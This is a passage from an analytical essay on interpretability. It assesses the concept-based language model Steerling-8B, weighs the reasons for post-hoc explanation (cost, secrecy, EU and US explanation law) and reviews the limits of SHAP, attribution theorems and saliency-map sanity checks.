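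Steerling-8B can also rank input tokens by how much they mattered to the output and retrieve similar training passages. The ranking uses Integrated Gradients, an existing post-hoc attribution method, with masked tokens as the reference point. Masks are a better reference point here because the model was trained to fill them in, so they already represent missing information. The retrieved passages show only similarity, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the passages caused the output.

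### What did the concept layer cost?

To isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without it: autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens in blocks. They trained several sizes of each at four levels of compute and fitted curves to the best loss at each level.

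In the autoregressive models, ten times more compute reduced the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. In the diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues describe the concept layer's effect on the loss as a small, fixed offset for each kind of model, and conclude that the performance lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

The team attributes the steeper curves partly to the library of concepts, which is the same size in every model. It takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, making that model unusually inefficient, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Taken literally, the curves imply that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones, but the team does not argue this.

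The experiments also cover a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The four levels run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for the concept models, a factor of 31. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B itself, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest concept model in the comparison. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the actual 2.72. That is a good forecast over such a distance, but it is evidence of how well concept models scale. Measuring how much the layer worsened the loss at that size would require an otherwise identical model without it.

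The table gives a rougher comparison, based on benchmarks. It shows the average percentage scores that Madsen and colleagues list for the base models on seven tests, and for versions tuned to follow instructions on six tests, some of which differ from the first seven.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
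| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B's base model scores about 11% below the average of the other models, which used between 2 and 16 times as much training compute. This matches the team's summary of "within approximately 10%". The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, scores about 26% below the average. The other models are small, and most date from 2023 and 2024, so they were already old when Steerling-8B appeared.

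The shortfall may have little to do with the concept layer. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, and its first training data contained little mathematics or code. The team also hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. A second stage of training fixed much of this. The models differ in too many ways for the benchmarks to isolate the effect of each difference, but the results show that a concept-based language model can reach a useful level, which nobody had demonstrated at this size.

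### How much of a prediction passes through named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction tuning. It is tempting to read this as saying that named concepts account for almost 90% of each prediction. But the measure counts the unnamed concepts too:

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

If the named concepts add 1 point to a token's score, the unnamed concepts add 6 and the leftover adds 1, the reported contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together. The named concepts supplied only 1/8, so the reported figure is an upper limit on their share.

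Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling-8B's named concepts separately. They measured how the hidden state responds to small changes in the input, and how much of that response they could reconstruct from the responses of the most active concepts. About 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the named ones, were enough to reconstruct nearly all of it. They conclude that human-labelled concepts substantially mediate the model's predictions.

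That conclusion goes too far. The calculation left out the unnamed concepts, so it indicates how many named concepts matter but not how they compare with the unnamed ones. Reconstructing a response from 500 directions also doesn't establish that the directions are labeled correctly. And 500 concepts are too many for anyone to check. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only 16, the model's predictions got worse. Their work isn't wholly independent of Steerling either, since Barbiero gave feedback on the Steerling manuscript.

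Their experiments with small models are more informative. They trained five language models on simple children's stories with 623 concepts and compared perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. A model that used only named concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model, so the named concepts carried far too little information to write well. Adding a leftover channel of unnamed information closed most of the gap.

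One of the five models had a new kind of leftover channel. The concept part learns from its own errors, as if the channel did not exist, and the channel learns only to correct what remains. This keeps the channel from learning what the concepts could have captured. The model had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models, and changing a concept affected its output about twice as much as in a model with an unrestricted channel. But when the channel was switched off, its perplexity rose to about that of the concepts-only model. Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. Their results suggest the narrower conclusion that a well-designed model can gain accuracy from an unreadable part without weakening the readable one.

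Guide Labs found the same limit and kept the leftover channel in Steerling. Removing it from a smaller version with about 1.5 billion parameters raised the concept contribution to 1 by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would give 25%.

### A readable layer on an unreadable network

All the concept-based designs are open to the objection that they make only the end of the computation readable. In Steerling-8B, a person can see that a football concept added points to "goal", but not how 32 transformer layers classified the passage as being about football. Madsen and colleagues point out that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of a much larger model. That keeps the overhead low, but as models grow, a larger share of each one lies outside the readable part.

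Gao and colleagues' test is a partial reply. It requires that a model use its readable parts to compute its output. Concept bottlenecks pass because changing a concept changes the answer. A probe fitted to a finished model fails because the model never uses the probe. Gao and colleagues also accept models with side channels as intrinsically interpretable, though they acknowledge that the explanations of these models match the computation less closely.

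Steerling-8B is hard to classify. Its leftover is what remains after subtracting the concepts, so adding the three parts back together returns exactly the original hidden state. In normal use, the layer therefore only divides what reaches the output into labelled and unlabelled amounts, without restricting it. Still, training shaped the hidden state around this division, so it is more than a description added afterwards. For example, the team randomly switched off the leftover during training to discourage the model from relying on it. Editing one concept's term while holding the other terms fixed also changes the token's score by exactly the predicted amount.

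Controlling the model through its concepts was harder. Near the end of the first training stage, the team tried to steer the model by adding a concept's own vector to its earlier layers. Text quality dropped, and roughly a third of the concepts, the less common ones, never activated at any strength. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency. In short trials of the second training stage, that balance improved somewhat even without training for steering, and improved further when the team also trained the model to respond to the added vectors.

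Passing the path test also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. A leaky "black wings" score lies on the path, and changing it has the predicted effect, but the label leaves out half of what the score represents. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require that each description be accurate and that the readable parts account for a stated share of the prediction. Their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. On those terms, Steerling-8B gives better-grounded answers to some questions than tools applied to an ordinary model, such as saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, which have their own faults, but it isn't readable in the way that a rule list or a GAM is.

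### Does the lack of an alternative explain the focus on post-hoc work?

Probably none of the leading general-purpose language models is interpretable by design. The largest concept-based model has eight billion parameters and performs worse than ordinary models of its size, and weight-sparse models require far too much computation to compete. Developers don't publish the full designs of their best models, so an exception is possible, but a company that had built one would have good reason to advertise it.

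The lack of an alternative explains much of the post-hoc work on large language models. In 2023, anyone who wanted to know why a capable model gave a particular answer had to study a model that already existed. The same is still true for the models most people use. Steerling-8B does not explain those models, because its concepts describe only its own computation.

A lack of interpretable alternatives is a weaker explanation for post-hoc research on image classifiers. Prototype networks have been available since 2019 and concept bottlenecks since 2020, often with a loss of only a few points of accuracy. B-cos networks, available since 2022, lose less. Researchers who kept producing heat maps of ordinary classifiers therefore had other options, although concept labels cost money and none of these designs makes the whole network readable.

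The shortage also results partly from the field's own choices. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B's first stage in about 21 days on 320 A100 processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. That is expensive for a university but modest for a large AI company. Such a company could have tried something similar years earlier, so the absence of a good interpretable language model before 2026 is weak evidence that one was impossible to build.

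## What reasons other than accuracy favour post-hoc methods?

Post-hoc methods are easy to add to an existing model, they let companies keep their models secret, and they can satisfy the main legal duties to explain a decision. Interpretable models can also take longer to compute and need more expertise. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) attributes the preference for post-hoc methods to an assumed loss of accuracy, but doesn't measure how much that assumption matters. The evidence for the other reasons is uneven. Researchers have timed some interpretable algorithms, and statutes and a court case document the legal and commercial reasons, but the claims about expertise and publishing are mostly assertions.

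### Convenience

A post-hoc method can explain a complex model without reducing its performance, as Pi (2023) notes in *Beyond XAI*. This is true by definition, because the method leaves the model unchanged. It is an advantage for an organisation that already uses a black box. A bank that replaces its credit model has to train a new one, get it approved and connect it to its other software, whereas it could run SHAP on the old one the same day. An auditor who can send inputs to a model but cannot retrain it can only use a post-hoc method.

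For a new project, the advantage is much smaller. Free software for fitting EBMs has been available since 2019, and using it takes an analyst about as much effort as fitting boosted trees and then running SHAP.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had tried to explain a model. The main results cover the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques. An appendix covers the other nine, who had used only interpretable models. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method.

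| Reason for choosing the method | Used post-hoc methods (34 people) | Used only interpretable models (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Popular | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% | 33.3% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that availability and community norms guide the choice of method more than formal guarantees do. That is a fair reading of the first column, but the figures don't show why people prefer post-hoc methods to interpretable models, because respondents were asked why they had picked a specific method within the class they already used. Someone who ticked "easy to implement" may have meant that SHAP was easier to install than another attribution method. Users of interpretable models also cited ease about as often as everyone else.

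The sample has other limits. Of the 34, 70.6% were academics and only six people worked in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The two groups differ on rigour and on how much they said their method had helped. Seven of the nine users of interpretable models said it had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. With only nine people in one group, either difference could be due to chance.

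Post-hoc methods also seem easier to run than to use well. Of the 34 people, 26.5% were unsure how to set a method's parameters, 23.5% had not known which method to choose, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

### The cost of computing a small model

Finding the best small model is a hard search problem. Rudin writes the goal as choosing, from a family of models such as rule lists, the model f that minimises

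share of training cases that f gets wrong + λ × size of f

For a rule list, λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of ten rules with 30% error scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. A list of three rules with 33% error scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, so the shorter list has the better score. The seven extra rules add 0.07 to the penalty but reduce the error by only 0.03.

The difficulty is the number of possible rule lists. Suppose there are 100 possible conditions, each rule uses a different one to predict yes or no, and the list ends with a default prediction. There are about 15.5 million such lists with three rules and 578 billion with five. Each further rule multiplies the number by almost 200.

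Training a neural network doesn't require this kind of search because the weights can change by tiny amounts. Gradients show which small changes would reduce the error, and the training algorithm makes those changes repeatedly. A rule is either in the list or not, so there is no gradient for choosing rules. Saliency maps take little computation because they also use the network's gradients.

One shortcut is to add rules one at a time and then delete those that don't help. Rudin warns that this can produce a model with 200 conditions when five would have been just as accurate. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list for predicting rearrest, still finds the best list but discards many candidates at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, where lower is better, and two rules at the start of another list already get 35% of all cases wrong. Later rules cannot correct those cases,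 because a reader stops at the first rule that fits. Every list that starts with those two rules must therefore score at least 0.37 (0.35 for the errors plus 0.02 for the two rules), so the algorithm can skip them all.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for an optimal small decision tree, took about 100 times as long to train as a standard tree algorithm. The standard algorithm also produces readable trees, so the extra time comes from searching for the best small tree rather than from making it readable. The absolute times were still modest. Each job ran on a single processor core, and once the settings had been chosen, no model was allowed more than five minutes of training. A hospital could easily run such jobs, though the search can become impractical on larger problems.

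Post-hoc methods also take computing time for every explanation. LIME needed about three seconds to explain a prediction from a large random forest on a 2016 laptop. At that rate, explaining a million loan decisions would take about 35 days. An interpretable model needs heavy computation only during training, because its explanation comes with the prediction.

Saving computation is a weak reason to prefer post-hoc methods for most tabular data. It is a much stronger reason for language models, where weight-sparse transformers, which are easier to interpret, need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

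### Expertise

Interpretable models also take more human effort, according to Rudin. Someone who knows the field has to decide what would make a model readable there and help construct its features. For a hospital's risk score, that could mean choosing sensible age bands, making sure the predicted risk never falls as a disease gets worse, and finding out whether doctors prefer points or curves. Pi mentions a similar difficulty in reducing complicated data to a few meaningful features.

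Rudin accepts that a black box is much easier to use when the data are clean and complete, and she says that many organisations have no analysts who can build interpretable models. She replies that in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. She adds that a black box with a separate explanation leaves the organisation with two models to troubleshoot.

These claims are plausible, but Rudin gives no figures for the hours or money involved. Her complaint that researchers learn deep learning and not interpretable modelling is also plausible, but it rests on her teaching experience, not a survey of courses. The practitioner survey provides weak evidence that experience matters. None of the nine people who used only interpretable models had less than three years' experience in machine learning, compared with about a quarter of the other 34. With such a small group,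 this difference could be due to chance.

Some scientists also believe that black boxes can uncover hidden patterns in data. Rudin suspects they believe this partly because they have difficulty building good interpretable models. She argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too.

That holds only if the interpretable model can express the pattern. An EBM, for example, misses effects that depend on three features at once. An analyst who doesn't know what form the patterns take has good reason to start with a flexible model and examine it afterwards. The results might then suggest which interpretable model to build.

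### Secrecy and profit

Rudin thinks commercial interests are the hardest obstacle to interpretable models, and the only one that cannot be overcome without a change in policy. A company that charges for each prediction sells access to something its customers cannot reproduce. If a few published rules worked equally well, customers could apply them for free. She sees no clear business model for the three-rule list that matches COMPAS in accuracy.

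Rudin also argues that secrecy lets companies profit from models without being responsible for their mistakes. If a clerk mistypes an entry in a complicated risk survey, a prisoner may spend extra years in prison while the company that designed the survey loses nothing. She compares such companies to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

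Rudin's own examples show that secrecy can also have benefits. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong because the model was proprietary. But she concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to reveal its models.

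Companies' defence of this secrecy is well documented. In an Austrian case that reached the EU's highest court, the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling a customer anything more about how it had scored her.

It is less clear how much secrecy explains the focus on post-hoc research. A company can keep an interpretable model secret too, which makes it a black box to customers. But a simple model is hard to keep secret once people can query it. Anyone who could query the toy loan model four times, once for each combination of debt and late payments, would know all of it. A complicated model is much harder to copy, and post-hoc methods let its owner explain individual decisions without publishing the model. This gives vendors a reason to favour post-hoc explanation, but it doesn't apply to a hospital that builds a model for its own use,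 or to most academics.

Companies can also make money from interpretable models by charging for something other than predictions. Guide Labs sells a product based on its interpretable language model, and a company called Interpretable AI sells software for building decision trees. Rudin was unimpressed by that software's results, which were reportedly often no better than those of the 1984 CART algorithm.

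Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a model if they know how it works. Rudin answers that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, the way to improve the score is to become more creditworthy, and publishing the formula does no harm.

Her answer works when the model's inputs are causes of the outcome, such as debts that a borrower could pay off, but not when the inputs are only signs of the outcome. For example, a bank's fraud model might look for payments just below a reporting limit. A fraudster who learns this can choose different amounts and keep committing fraud, and the bank may have no better signal to use.

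The risk of gaming doesn't favour post-hoc explanations over interpretable models. A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant exactly what to change, which is also what someone trying to game the system would want to know. If gaming is a serious danger, the model's owner should be wary of giving any detailed explanation. Rudin offers no data on how common gaming is, and the dispute can't be settled without it.

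### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union and the United States give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but none of the three rules below requires the model itself to be interpretable.

| Rule | What the affected person can get | Is an interpretable model required? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision, and usually a chance to contest it | No |
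| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | An explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The main reasons for a refusal of credit | No |

The GDPR is the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

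Rudin pointed out in 2018 that this was a right to an explanation, not to an interpretable model. She added that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The EU's Court of Justice answered part of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

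The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Counterfactual explanations, a standard post-hoc method, provide this information.

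The judgment allows companies to keep using black boxes and comes close to recommending a post-hoc format. But the words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible account of the model is not enough, which favours models whose explanations are exact. Interpretable models don't satisfy the judgment automatically either. A lender could probably show a customer a short scoring sheet, but would have to summarise a GAM with forty curves.

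The court also limited the use of trade secrecy. National law cannot automatically deny access when a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must instead give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The company can therefore still keep its model from the public.

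Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the organisation that used the AI system. It can apply even when a person made the final decision, as long as the decision relied on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affected someone. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

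It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on this right, set out in Article 86, before 2 December 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems were not ready, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply to credit scoring and similar uses until 2 December 2027.

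The Act comes closest to requiring interpretable models in Article 13, one of the postponed duties. Under this article, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Because the requirement concerns the output, a developer could try to meet it with a black box and a good explanation tool.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the main reasons. Pi observes that this gives the applicant something to contest. A ranked list of feature attributions is a convenient format for these reasons. In the loan example, SHAP would put late payments first and debt second. A scoring sheet would work just as well, since the lender could list the items that cost the applicant the most points.

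All three rules create demand for explanations and leave the choice of model to the organisation. For a company that already has a black box, adding a post-hoc method will often be the cheapest response. The law has also influenced research directly. Wachter and colleagues named the GDPR in the subtitle of their paper on counterfactual explanations.

In the practitioner survey, only three of the 34 people who used post-hoc methods (8.8%) mentioned compliance as a goal. The share would probably be higher among banks and insurers, which have to answer to regulators, but the result suggests that most academic users are not motivated by the law.

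### Publication incentives

Researchers may also have professional reasons to work on post-hoc methods. A general method such as SHAP can be useful to people in medicine, finance and materials science, all of whom may cite it, whereas a scoring sheet for sleep apnea is useful mainly to people who treat that condition. The high citation counts of the SHAP and LIME papers are consistent with this argument, but they don't show what motivated other researchers or how often a typical post-hoc paper is cited.

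Some evidence suggests that the field rewards new methods. Most explainability papers at the main machine-learning conferences propose one, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% included a user study. They suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slow and expensive. They also urge reviewers to give proper credit for defining a problem well or fitting an explanation into people's work, which implies that reviewers give too little, though they did not examine reviewers' decisions.

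Rewarding new methods does not necessarily favour post-hoc ones, because interpretable methods such as CORELS and the EBM are also general, and researchers in any field can apply them to their own tabular data. At the same conferences, more papers claim to be about interpretable models than about post-hoc explanation. The incentive seems to mainly discourage the slower work of building and testing one good model for one hospital or court. Testing whether it also favours post-hoc research would require comparing acceptance rates and citations for post-hoc and interpretable methods of similar quality.

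## Do post-hoc explanations describe what the model computes?

Many post-hoc explanations are true of the model but much less informative than they look. SHAP, for example, reduces a model's behaviour to a few numbers, which can be the same for models that behave quite differently. Some saliency methods are even less informative, giving nearly the same picture whatever the network has learned. The most dependable explanations are narrow claims that someone can check by running the model.

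### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation of a model that is too complicated to read must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. Afroogh and colleagues restate this as a dilemma in which the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

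The argument works against a surrogate model meant to replace the black box on every input, but not against every explanation, because an explanation can be true without being complete. For example, "Without the late payments, this applicant's risk would be 20%" is exactly true of the toy loan model, though nobody could rebuild the model from it. Anyone with access to the model can check whether the statement is faithful with a single query.

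Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people cannot trust explanations with that error rate. How serious this is depends on whether the person receiving an explanation can check it. An auditor who can query the black box can run both models on the case at hand and discard the surrogate's explanation if the outputs differ. A rejected applicant who receives only the surrogate's explanation knows at most the average error rate.

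The errors may also occur where they matter most. If a lender's model approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time but is wrong about every rejection.

### The right predictions from the wrong inputs

Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs may not describe how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

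Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, with 10 points at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. Half the people in group A are 20 and the other half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. The formula

score = 18 − 0.4 × age − 2 (if the person is in group B)

reproduces every score exactly. It uses group membership to make up for the bend in the age curve, which a straight line cannot follow. The surrogate agrees with the model on 100% of the data and is still wrong about what the model computes.

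Changing the group on someone's record and rerunning the model would expose the mistake, because the score would stay the same. Outsiders usually cannot run that test on a proprietary model.

Rudin's objection concerns how COMPAS works, so it doesn't show whether the scores are fair. A score that ignores race can still be higher on average for one racial group, and a surrogate may describe that pattern correctly. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and either term would fit ProPublica's linear model.

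SHAP and LIME are less prone to this error than a surrogate fitted to recorded scores, because they change the inputs and rerun the model. In its usual form, SHAP gives zero attribution to a feature the model ignores. A conditional version fills in a missing feature with values that are typical given the other features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work showing that this version can give a large attribution to a completely irrelevant feature.

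### Two loan models with the same Shapley values

SHAP can also mislead without any error in the calculation. The table compares the toy loan model with a second one.

| High debt | Late payments | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% | 10% |
| yes | no | 20% | 30% |
| no | yes | 30% | 40% |
| yes | yes | 60% | 60% |

For the applicant with both risk factors, the Shapley values are 20 points for debt and 30 for late payments under both models. In the first model, these are averages over the two orders in which the factors can be added. In the second, each factor adds the same number of points in either order.

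Now suppose the applicant pays off the debt. The risk falls to 30% under the first model but only to 40% under the second. If the applicant clears up only the late payments instead, the risk falls to 20% under the first model and 30% under the second. A lender that rejects anyone above 25% would then approve the loan if it used the first model, but would require the applicant to fix both problems if it used the second.

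Both attributions are correct as averages, but they leave out what the applicant needs to know. Each model has four outputs, and SHAP reduces them to a base value and two attributions. A model with 20 yes-or-no features can have more than a million different outputs, but SHAP explains each prediction with 21 numbers.

If an applicant knew that the lender's model was additive, like the second one, they could read the effect of paying off the debt directly from the Shapley value. The same Shapley values are therefore more useful to someone who already knows what kind of model produced them.

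### What an attribution can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction for an input and its average prediction over some reference inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, have both properties.

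Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to tell whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Any rule for deciding this has a sensitivity (how often it detects a fall when there is one) and a specificity (how often it correctly reports no fall). The theorem takes the worst case over all the models that the user considers possible, and shows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

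A coin flip that ignores the attribution achieves 0.5 on both, which meets this limit, so no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

In a model with one feature, such as income, completeness forces the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If the model predicts a 40% risk for an applicant and 40% on average, income gets an attribution of zero. The predicted risk could still be rising or falling steeply at that applicant's income, because the curve can bend elsewhere to keep the average at 40%.

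The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to do this, as even modest neural networks are. It also concerns only guarantees, so attributions might still do well on the models people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and took 20 test examples. To get the true answers, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions showed which direction raised the output and whether the model was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

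The test did not suit SHAP, because both questions were about small changes and SHAP compares an input with the whole dataset. But people do use SHAP to judge the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that the rules had no effect on the survival results.

### How simple does the model have to be?

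The next question is how much a reader must know about a model before an explanation becomes useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. This is a low standard, because learning something about a tiny region around the input is enough to meet it.

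| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Rule with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest one | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the output can change only at a limited rate, or the tree's depth has a limit |

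SHAP fails this test even for GAMs if their curves can jump anywhere. It gives age's exact contribution for an applicant aged 40, but if the curve can jump at 40½, the contribution at 41 could be anything. Explaining more cases doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

Günther and colleagues suspect that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. This supports Rudin's view, but for a different reason. Rudin argues that an explanation of a complicated model cannot be complete, while Günther and colleagues show that such an explanation may not support any firm conclusion about other cases.

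Günther and colleagues' negative results depend on the reader knowing almost nothing about the model. A developer who limits a decision tree to six levels, for example, can report that limit with the explanation. Comparable limits are much harder to establish for a large neural network. The results also don't show that explanations usually mislead. Günther and colleagues accept that the lack of guarantees may not be a big problem when exploring data or debugging code, but they think it is one in legal and safety-critical settings.

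Another response is to change the rules for attribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive, and builds attributions from very simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to methods without completeness, but such methods can still fail to answer an applicant's question.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information about default. Training a model twice with different random seeds can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that puts one feature above the other and stays the same after retraining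 must be wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

SHAP correctly describes what each of those models computes, but this theorem is a reason not to treat one model's ranking as a fact about borrowers. Readable models have the same problem. Lasso, a form of linear regression that drops features to stay short, may keep one of two correlated features and give the other no weight. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties, but those averages don't describe the single model a lender uses.

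### Saliency maps of random networks

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images.

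Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several groups of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible. But the positive and negative signs in the maps lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately, a change that someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed.

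The choice of images may explain part of these results. If a photo contains only one object, almost any map is likely to highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different. The paper accepts that a method is useless for debugging if its maps don't depend on the model.

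Recent methods still differ in how much their maps change when a network's weights are randomised. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested its method, SEAMS, on 100 ImageNet photos before and after randomising the whole network. The selected regions overlapped by only about 4%, so the maps depend heavily on what the network has learned. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised just the last three layers of an image network. The maps from one of its methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps.

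A method can pass the test without explaining anything. For example, a program that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots. Even a map that depends on the network can leave out what people want to know. Rudin shows a photo of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps indicate which pixels mattered, but not how the network used them. She also objects to the common practice of showing only the map for the correct label, since readers then can't see that the maps for other labels look the same.

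### When explanation methods disagree

People who use several post-hoc explanation methods often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

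Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. One is the share of features that two methods' top lists have in common, so two top-five lists that share three features score 0.6. A stricter measure counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. They then compared six methods on four datasets:

- **Tables:** For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings with a negative correlation for several defendants.
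- **Text:** The researchers compared the top 11 words in news sentences. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words had the same position in both lists.
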